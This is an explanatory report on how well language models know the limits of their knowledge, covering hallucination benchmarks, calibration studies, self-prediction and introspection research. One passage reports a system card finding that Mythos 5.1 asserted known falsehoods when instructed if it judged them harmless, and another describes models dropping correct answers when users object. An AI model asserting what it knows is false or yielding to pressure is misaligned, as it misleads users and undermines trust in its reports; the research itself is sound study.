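Language models have no instrument for measuring right and wrong, but this doesn't rule out moral knowledge. People have no such instrument either, and they can know that slavery is wrong. Human moral judgements also shift for poor reasons. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected even professional philosophers' judgements.

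However, the reply puts people and models in the same position without showing that either can certify the limits of their moral knowledge. People rarely accept moral advice just because the adviser is confident. They ask for reasons, raise objections and consider how the adviser has treated others. A model can give reasons too, and a reader can weigh them. An argument against eating meat is equally good whether the model gives its conclusion a probability of 60% or 80%, so the stated confidence adds little the reader can use.

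A popular model may also give much the same moral advice to millions, which could weaken the disagreement that helps people notice moral mistakes. A person with poor moral judgement misleads a few friends, who will probably hear other views from other people.

### How good the evidence must be

Whether a model should answer a question depends on values, even when the question is purely factual. Suppose one person asks what year a song came out, and a parent asks for the highest safe dose of a medicine for a child. The model is 80% confident in both answers and well calibrated on both kinds of question. If a wrong year does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 50%, so the model should answer. But if a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model would need 99% confidence to answer, so it should refer the parent to a pharmacist.

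The number 99 comes from a judgement about how bad it is to poison a child compared with leaving the child untreated for a while, not from any fact about the medicine. If the child is getting worse and no pharmacist is within reach, saying nothing also does harm, and it may be right to act on weaker evidence. Calling an answer reliable therefore involves a judgement about what is at stake, even if nobody has stated it.

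Richard Rudner made this argument about scientists in 1953. He said they should want more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept either claim, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A model can do this too, but reporting a probability of 80% does not alone certify the answer. Rudner's argument also applies to the probability itself, since anyone who reports 80% has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

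In Demir's tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own gave 18.4 wrong citations per 100 questions and sent 3.0 questions to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answers only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4, but unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7. If a wrong citation is no worse than an unnecessary review, the totals are 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 with agreement required, so Gemini does slightly better alone. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the totals are 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 = 95.0 and 5 × 9.4 + 12.7 = 59.7, so requiring agreement is clearly better. Demir knew of no study that had measured how much worse a wrong citation really is.

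Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using a tool, not its vendor, should decide how much risk to accept. This is reasonable when the user bears the loss, but often other people share it. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Similarly, a child could be harmed by a wrong dose but doesn't choose how sure a parent must be about it. Taranukhin and Shwartz would build some protection into how legal models are scored. If a reply to a high-risk question presented an unsupported deadline as settled law, it would get zero for how it handled the request, even if it also included a suitable warning.

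## How often are models right about what they know?

After a law firm or a parent decides how much risk to accept, they still need to know how often a model's answers are right and how often it answers when it should have declined. Researchers can measure both by testing the model on questions whose answers they already know.

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly plain text predictors without assistant training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave the options closely matched how often those options were right. The format mattered a good deal, as replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated. A similar option also caused problems in Demir's legal test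 four years later.

For open questions, the model wrote an answer, and the researchers then measured P(True), the probability the model assigned to that answer being correct. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They did even better when they first saw several other answers they had given to the same question.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. When models trained on trivia were tested on mathematics and coding questions, their predictions still helped to identify the ones they could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The predictions might have reflected how hard a question is for anyone rather than what the particular model knew, so the researchers compared two models of about equal ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better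 at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the predictions were at least partly about the model itself.

Many later studies asked finished assistants to state their confidence in words or numbers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites a long list of these that found the stated confidence too high. People are often overconfident too. In one of the cited studies, which used trivia and hand-drawn pictures, models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

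### Knowing more and knowing when to stop

Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. For example, the correct answer to one question about the heating value of a kind of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" counts as wrong.

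Models get no search tool or supplied text. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades the replies, and the benchmark reports two main figures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

An error subtracts as much from the net score as a right answer adds (L = 1). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers.

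At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised version of the benchmark, gave Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newer models, an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, which is 22 ÷ (100 − 68), or about 69%.

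For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share of questions it got right, then

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54,

so c = 0.65 ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. It was wrong on 11% of the remaining 41%, which is about 5% of all questions. The table fills in other missing figures by the same arithmetic.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
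|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. Excluding partly correct replies, about 93% of Carbon's answers are right, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses L points, Fable scores 68 − 22L and Carbon scores 59 − 5L, so Fable comes out ahead only if an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.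 At L = 3, Fable would score 2 and Carbon 44, though Fable might answer fewer questions if the prompt stated that penalty.

Fable's hallucination rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of its answers are false. The rate also rises as a model learns more, if the number of wrong answers stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable were both wrong on 22% of the questions in their versions of the test, but Haiku's rate was 26% because it answered fewer questions correctly and abstained on many more.

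The hallucination rate also counts wrong answers that were reasonable to attempt. The hypothetical model that gave 70% confidence to all 100 of its answers was perfectly calibrated and, at L = 1, right to answer every question, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. The rate is a good measure of how often a model declines to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, but a high rate does not prove that the model misjudged its chances of being right.

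### A year of results

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth against the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. A year later, the best score was 54 on a revised version of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so the improvement on the original questions was probably even larger.

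Hallucination rates have not fallen so steadily. In spring 2026 the newsletter karozieminski gave rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A few months later Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and net score, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about its release, notes that it ranked only 15th at avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's models had held the three lowest hallucination rates at launch. By November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

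Model rankings vary by subject. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A certificate based on the overall score could therefore overstate a model's reliability in one field and understate it in another.

Developers publish results from similar tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. The results for its next large model were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. In effect, the additional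 answers were about as likely to be wrong as right. The change makes little difference if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but for questions about drug doses, where errors can do more harm, the older model would be better.

Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A test of knowledge cannot detect this, because the model gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one.

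How often a model abstains also depends on the questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 70.8% of the AA-Omniscience questions right. Anthropic also tested it in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. There it was wrong on 12.1% and said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about a third right. The summary calls this "well-calibrated", but the figures don't establish that. They show that the model was cautious on hard material, but not how many of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

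### Questions a model should not be able to answer

Most AA-Omniscience questions have an answer that some model might know. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built a set of 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter are about invented people, places, organisations, ideas and works, a quarter about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and a quarter about very obscure facts. In the last quarter, the model reads a document with the relevant value blacked out and has to say that the value is missing.

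Their score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient or EHQ, combines three measurements:

EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of false answers + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance is the share that are not flatly wrong, and calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error of the model's unhedged answers. The weights reflect a judgement that a flatly wrong reply is the worst outcome.

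The 14 models in the analysis scored between 0.31 and 0.81. The table breaks down the results for five of these models, with shares calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Flatly right | Flatly wrong | Calibration error | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 4% | 39% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
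| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Models that held back more often were not reliably better calibrated. Haiku 4.5 held back the most of the 14 models, but GPT-5.4-mini, which held back much less, had better-calibrated confidence in the answers it gave. The correlation between holding back and calibration was 0.33 (interval −0.20 to 0.67), and a sample this small cannot rule out a moderate link.

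GPT-5.4-mini stated answers without any hedge even though, when asked separately, it rated them on average as no more likely to be right than wrong. Only about 12% of these unhedged answers were right. Its average confidence in them can exceed that figure by at most its calibration error of 37 points, so it was at most 49%.

When Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back into 259 of the documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so their low scores did not come from an inability to read. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right. Nearly all the models also identified when the value was missing. Since they answered when it was present, they were not refusing everything in that category. The other three categories had no such comparison, so a model that refused ordinary questions about real people would score just as well on the questions about invented people.

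Noticing a gap in a document also seems to be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the blacked-out documents but tenth on the invented entities, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh on the documents and first on the entities. A company whose chatbot answers from company files therefore can't rely on a test with invented entities to show whether the chatbot will notice when those files lack an answer.

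The scores are rough. A program sorted the 42,000 replies, and two people labelled 560 of them by hand. The people agreed closely with each other but much less with the program. It rated restraint about 14 points too low on average, and its errors differed between model families. The same four Claude models came top under the hand labels, so the broad order is more trustworthy than the exact scores. The models also ran with extended reasoning off, though many people now leave it on.

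The confidence figures did not always mean the same thing. The prompt told models to report zero if they gave no answer, but they did so for between 7% and 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Some reported 95% or more, perhaps as their confidence that declining was right. Şenol and colleagues therefore left abstentions out of the calibration score.

### Predicting success at a task

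A coding agent needs to judge whether it can finish a job, preferably before it starts. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models, where they were also less overconfident.

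In a second experiment, a model chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts, offered one at a time. It earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for code that failed, and it saw the result of each contract it accepted. Half of the contracts were within its ability, so it would break even on average by accepting them all. With perfect judgement, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

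Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and continued to earn roughly nothing. Sonnet improved by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling which would succeed, since its AUC did not rise. Suppose a model accepts the half of the contracts in which it has more confidence, and 65% of those succeed. It then earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 15 cents per contract offered, using a confidence ranking that made no difference when it accepted every contract.

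All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, which were too high. This suggests that correcting the estimates would improve the decisions even if the models got no better at telling hard tasks from easy ones. But the correction requires someone to supply the results of past attempts, and several models learned little from those results.

It is also hard to tell from the contracts how much the models relied on self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with some substitutions for two models that came out later. A model could therefore do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself. Kadavath and colleagues had the same worry about predictions made from the question alone.

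In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs and re-estimated their chances of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first step. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs that would succeed, but they also gained it, more slowly, on those that would fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, and the study doesn't show whether current agents share the problem.

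### Limits that a model sets for itself

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let models set their own limits on what they could do, instead of deciding in advance what the models ought to know, and then examined how consistent those limits were. Models were overconfident on some kinds of task and too cautious on others, and were weakest on those involving time and context. The paper's main reported result is that even leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, were "not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time". That could mean that they were unsure in over 80% of cases, or that they were sure in at most 80%, which would be far less alarming.

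*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that minor changes to tasks could disrupt models' judgements of their own abilities, particularly those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It attributes this to memorisation. A model that has memorised a problem may judge that it can solve problems of that kind, and then fail on a slightly different one.

A user's doubt can have the same effect as a change of wording. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models then gave up correct answers, while others mostly kept them. The challenge contains no new evidence about the problem. A model can reasonably respond by rechecking its work, but if it abandons a sound proof because the user objected, its second answer is no better a guide to its knowledge than its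 first.

These studies can show that a stated limit is unreliable, because a model that gives two different limits for the same task must be wrong at least once. A model that gives the same limit every time passes these consistency tests, but that limit may still be wrong.

### What the tests miss

A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more often, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it instead declined 40 at random, it would get 36 right and 24 wrong on average. Its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to about 38% (24 wrong answers out of the 64 questions it didn't answer correctly).

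The net score penalizes this model, falling from 20 to 12, but it can reward a weaker one. A model that would get 30 right and 70 wrong scores −40 if it answers everything and about −20 if it declines half at random. Whenever a model is wrong more often than it is right, answering fewer questions improves its net score, even if it chooses which ones to skip at random.

Researchers have to make a model answer the questions it declined to find out whether its abstentions were well chosen. If it does as well on those as on the questions it chose to answer, its abstentions carried no information. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test with dated American facts, and GPT-5 was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. The published results for Gemini 4 Carbon do not include this comparison, so they show that it seldom gives a wrong answer but not how often it declines questions it could have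 answered correctly.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Jackson and colleagues kept questions that were hard for leading models, so the error rates should be higher than in everyday use. They also removed ambiguous questions, such as one about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price. Users often ask ambiguous questions, but this benchmark doesn't measure how well models handle them.

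A question can go into a test of this kind only if somebody already knows the answer, so a good score is weak evidence about problems that nobody has solved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quotes the card's account of trials in which teams used the model on difficult biology projects. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating how new small variations on existing work were. The teams' ideas had no answer key, so expert graders had to read and judge the reports.

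## What do models use to judge their own knowledge?

A language model has no list of which answers were right, so when it declines a question or gives its answer 60% confidence, it must be relying on something else in its weights or prompt. Researchers have identified several signals it could be using, and each of them misses some errors.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The most obvious signal is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. This is hard to interpret because one answer can take many forms. A model asked which country Lake Vänern is in might put most of its probability on answers that mean Sweden, but divide it among "Sweden", "It's in Sweden" and a dozen other wordings, so that no single wording has a high probability.

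In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed measuring the spread over meanings instead of wordings. Their method draws several answers to the same question, and a second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, p is a group's share of the answers, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the groups. Here are three possible sets of ten answers to the question about Vänern.

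| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different wordings of "Sweden" | 0 |
| Five "Sweden", three "Norway", two "Finland" | 1.49 |
| Ten "Norway" | 0 |

Counting each wording separately would have given the first set a score of log₂ 10 = 3.32, a false alarm that grouping by meaning removes. The mixed set scores high, as it should. But ten answers of "Norway" score the same as ten of "Sweden", whichever is correct, so semantic entropy did no better than chance on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected.

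A program outside the model calculates semantic entropy from several runs. During one run, the model has no access to the answers from the other runs. Its token probabilities contain some of the same information, and it could in principle use them when it states its confidence, but it does not always do so. In Mason and Anand's four small models, token entropy was a useful signal, while stated confidence was worse than chance.

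### Familiar names

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced part of the process by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines it. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises the finding, the model has a default refusal response, which features for "known entities" suppress. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept. When a name is familiar, the model produces what it has stored about that person or thing; otherwise, it replies that it can't answer.

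The refusal can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Suppose someone asks who first coached a famous tennis player, and the training text hardly ever mentioned the coach. The player's name is enough to switch off the refusal. The model still has to produce a next token, and with no coach stored it produces something that fits, such as a common surname from the player's country. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations begin when the refusal is wrongly switched off.

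Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions are active when the model can recall facts about a name, such as a known athlete's, and others when it cannot. By adjusting these directions, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about known people, or invent details about unknown people when it would otherwise have refused.

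A model can recognise a name and still have false facts stored about it. According to the forum post, the small open model Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic, and steering the features still worked on this wrong answer. Tests that use invented people, as a quarter of Şenol and colleagues' questions do, therefore cover the case in which name recognition works best, and do not show how a model handles an obscure question about a celebrity.

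### Reading uncertainty from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, like those of Tan and colleagues. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to predict whether the 65-billion-parameter version would be certain of the next token. If the small model is uncertain where the large one is certain, the small model probably lacks knowledge that the large one has. If both are uncertain, several continuations may be equally good.

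Probes trained on Wikipedia articles predicted the large model's certainty with an AUC above 0.9, and above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. To stop the probes from copying the small model's uncertainty, the researchers trained separate probes on tokens where the small model was about equally uncertain. The small model's activations therefore contain some information about whether it lacks knowledge or the text could reasonably continue in several ways.

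These probes learned to predict a larger model's certainty, which can differ from the truth. If the larger model assigns high certainty to a popular misconception, the probe will label the misconception as something the smaller model has yet to learn. A probe also shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues could address whether the model uses it because they changed the activations and saw the answers change.

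### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what ten open models learn when trained to estimate their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They added a probe and a small set of extra weights to each model, and trained these to predict that accuracy from the question and its options, before the model answered.

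The test questions came from topics left out of training. In medicine, the models trained on 18 categories, including surgery and psychiatry, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. In arithmetic, they trained on eight kinds of problem and were tested on a ninth, multiplication by a single digit.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the first comes from percentages the models wrote out and the second from a probe on their activations. The models also received the questions as raw text, without the chat format that some of them were trained on, which may have made their written percentages worse.

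Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, a measure of how strongly the model's probability concentrates on one option. For a question with M options,

output consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability.

On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), although the model was trained to predict accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly behaved the same way.

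Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. The entropy H is then about 0.168, and the output consistency is 1 − 0.168 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.88. The model's accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong, but the consistency is 0.88 either way. A confidence score that follows consistency therefore can't distinguish a consistently chosen wrong answer from a right one. This happened with Qwen3.5-9B on many medical questions. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often close to zero.

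Training can teach a model to judge its knowledge by the consistency of its answers, because consistency is usually a good guide to whether they are right. If a model is right on 80 of the 100 questions where its consistency is 0.88, and it has no other signal, predicting an 80% chance of being right on each one gives the smallest average squared error.

The models applied what they learned about consistency to new subjects, but mostly failed to do the same with accuracy. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely confidence followed consistency. The models also picked up consistency early in training. They learned later how accurate they were on the particular academic and medical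 questions they were training on, and this did not help with the held-out topics.

Because the probe sat at the end of the network, it may have just been picking up the answer probabilities that the network was about to produce. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on the medical and academic questions, but on arithmetic the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared.

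Their explanation is that following consistency resembles a first-person view, in which the model uses information about its own state, while following accuracy resembles the third-person view of someone who has watched the model do thousands of sums. This doesn't fully explain the 0.99. All the arithmetic test questions were of one kind, so knowing how well the model does on that kind would not distinguish one question from another. The trained model may have learned finer patterns in its failures. It may also have learned to multiply from its 108,000 training questions, and so could identify when the original version would choose the wrong product. Learning to multiply would fit the result with the halfway probe, since the calculation might not be finished by the halfway point.

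The models were small and compressed, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning may help a larger model detect a contradiction that it would miss if it answered immediately. But reasoning is less likely to help with an isolated fact, such as a date, that the model has learned wrongly. Yax and colleagues point out that people have a similar limitation. A 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they see reflects their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

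### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, reached a related conclusion by sorting errors according to how they arise. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", using the same association that would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a correct completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the association seems to mislead people too.)

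Researchers gave two open models 12,293 sentences to complete with facts from Wikidata, a public database. When a model was wrong, they blocked later parts of the computation from using the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the answer depended strongly on the name, and "unassociated" otherwise. In one unassociated error, a model gave "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it had no information.

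The table gives the AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

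All five signals are good at showing when the model is not drawing on anything it learned about the subject, but when it is, they show much less about whether the result is true. Cheang and colleagues also found that correct answers and associated errors both tend to concentrate the model's probability on few options, so a confidence score that follows output consistency should have the same weakness. Training the model to refuse had a similar problem, as it learned to refuse 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

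The paper's method makes some of this overlap unavoidable, since it identifies associated errors by one way in which they resemble correct answers. But interfering with other parts of the computation produced the same pattern, so the resemblance isn't limited to the feature used for sorting. The overlap is also incomplete, since an AUC of 0.69 is well above chance. Tan and colleagues' probes did even better on self-consistent errors in familiar kinds of question. Activations seem to contain some information about truth beyond recall, but too little to certify an answer.

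Associated errors are more common on well-known subjects. In the least popular of three groups, the model was right 5% of the time and made associated errors 1% of the time, so these were about 1% of its mistakes. In the most popular group, it was right 52% of the time and made associated errors 14% of the time, or about 29% of its mistakes. Users probably ask more about well-known people and places than about obscure ones, so they would encounter these errors, which are the hardest to detect, more often than a test on obscure facts suggests. A familiar name also didn't guarantee a correct answer from a model of this size, which was wrong 48% of the time in the most popular group.

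### Phrases of doubt copied from text

A model can learn when to write "I'm not sure" from how people use the phrase in its training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century, and gave it no later training as an assistant.

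They first measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. The average perplexity was 31 for 92 sentences about real historical events, 75 for 92 sentences about invented events, and 133 for sentences that added something fictional to a real event. One sentence in the last group correctly said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057, but added that he then presented the art of flying.

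The researchers conclude that the model internally separates real history from invention, but the scores for real and invented events overlap a good deal. If the scores were normally distributed, their averages and spreads would give an AUC of about 0.77. The model's surprise at a sentence may also reflect only that certain names and actions rarely occur together, not that the sentence is false.

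This surprise did not make the model express more doubt in its replies. When told that the explorer Zhang Qian had come back from India with the art of flight, it continued that the emperor was greatly pleased. It used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a useful warning would do. In the old texts, officials often begin with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model seems to have learned to use the formula in reply to the same kinds of questions.

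Chen and colleagues call the gap between 8.3% and 3.5% only suggestive because it comes from seven successive stages of a single training run. They found no such gap in seven English and Japanese models. The English models used phrases of doubt in roughly 4% of replies to both kinds of question, and the Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never used them.

The Chinese study concludes that language modelling alone does not produce the ability to say "I don't know". Its evidence does not support so broad a claim, since the largest of its eight models had 1.6 billion parameters and its comparison in English used only 30 questions. Kadavath and colleagues' much larger text predictors gave useful probabilities when asked whether an answer was true. The Chinese study does show that a phrase of doubt can follow a literary convention and be unrelated to the model's own uncertainty.

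Even assistants can choose the wrong words to express doubt. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models short stories, such as one about a toy hidden in a red, green or blue box. If the toy is not in the red box, it "may" be in the blue one, but if it is not in the green box either, it "has to" be in the blue one. The four smaller models chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the four larger ones 80% to 95%. The models did better when "has to" was correct than when "may" was, so their mistakes tended towards too much certainty. The prompt contained all the evidence, so a model that uses "may" badly in this setting is unlikely to use it well about its own memory.

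### Is any of this introspection?

A person can usually tell what they are thinking about without watching their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection in a language model as access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. The researchers tested for this by asking models to predict their own answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its reply if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would reply "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

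Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without specific training, so the researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

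Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then extracts the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why their models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. But predicting an answer does not certify that it is correct. A model could predict perfectly that it would give 15 June as someone's birthday and still be unable to tell whether the date was right because, as the paper notes, correctness depends on an objective truth that the model cannot directly access.

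Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that Llama might predict itself better without any introspection. A fairer test compares nearly identical models, and their 21 open models included copies of the same model whose training started from different random numbers. They measured which of two sentences each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical copy.

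A model's replies matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25, and matched its twin's about as well. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, including for strings of random words that had no correct continuation.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues looked for an ability that appears without such training, and tested only judgements about language. The objection also applies only partly to one of Binder and colleagues' results. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they changed its behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although it had been given no examples of predictions about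 the new behaviour.

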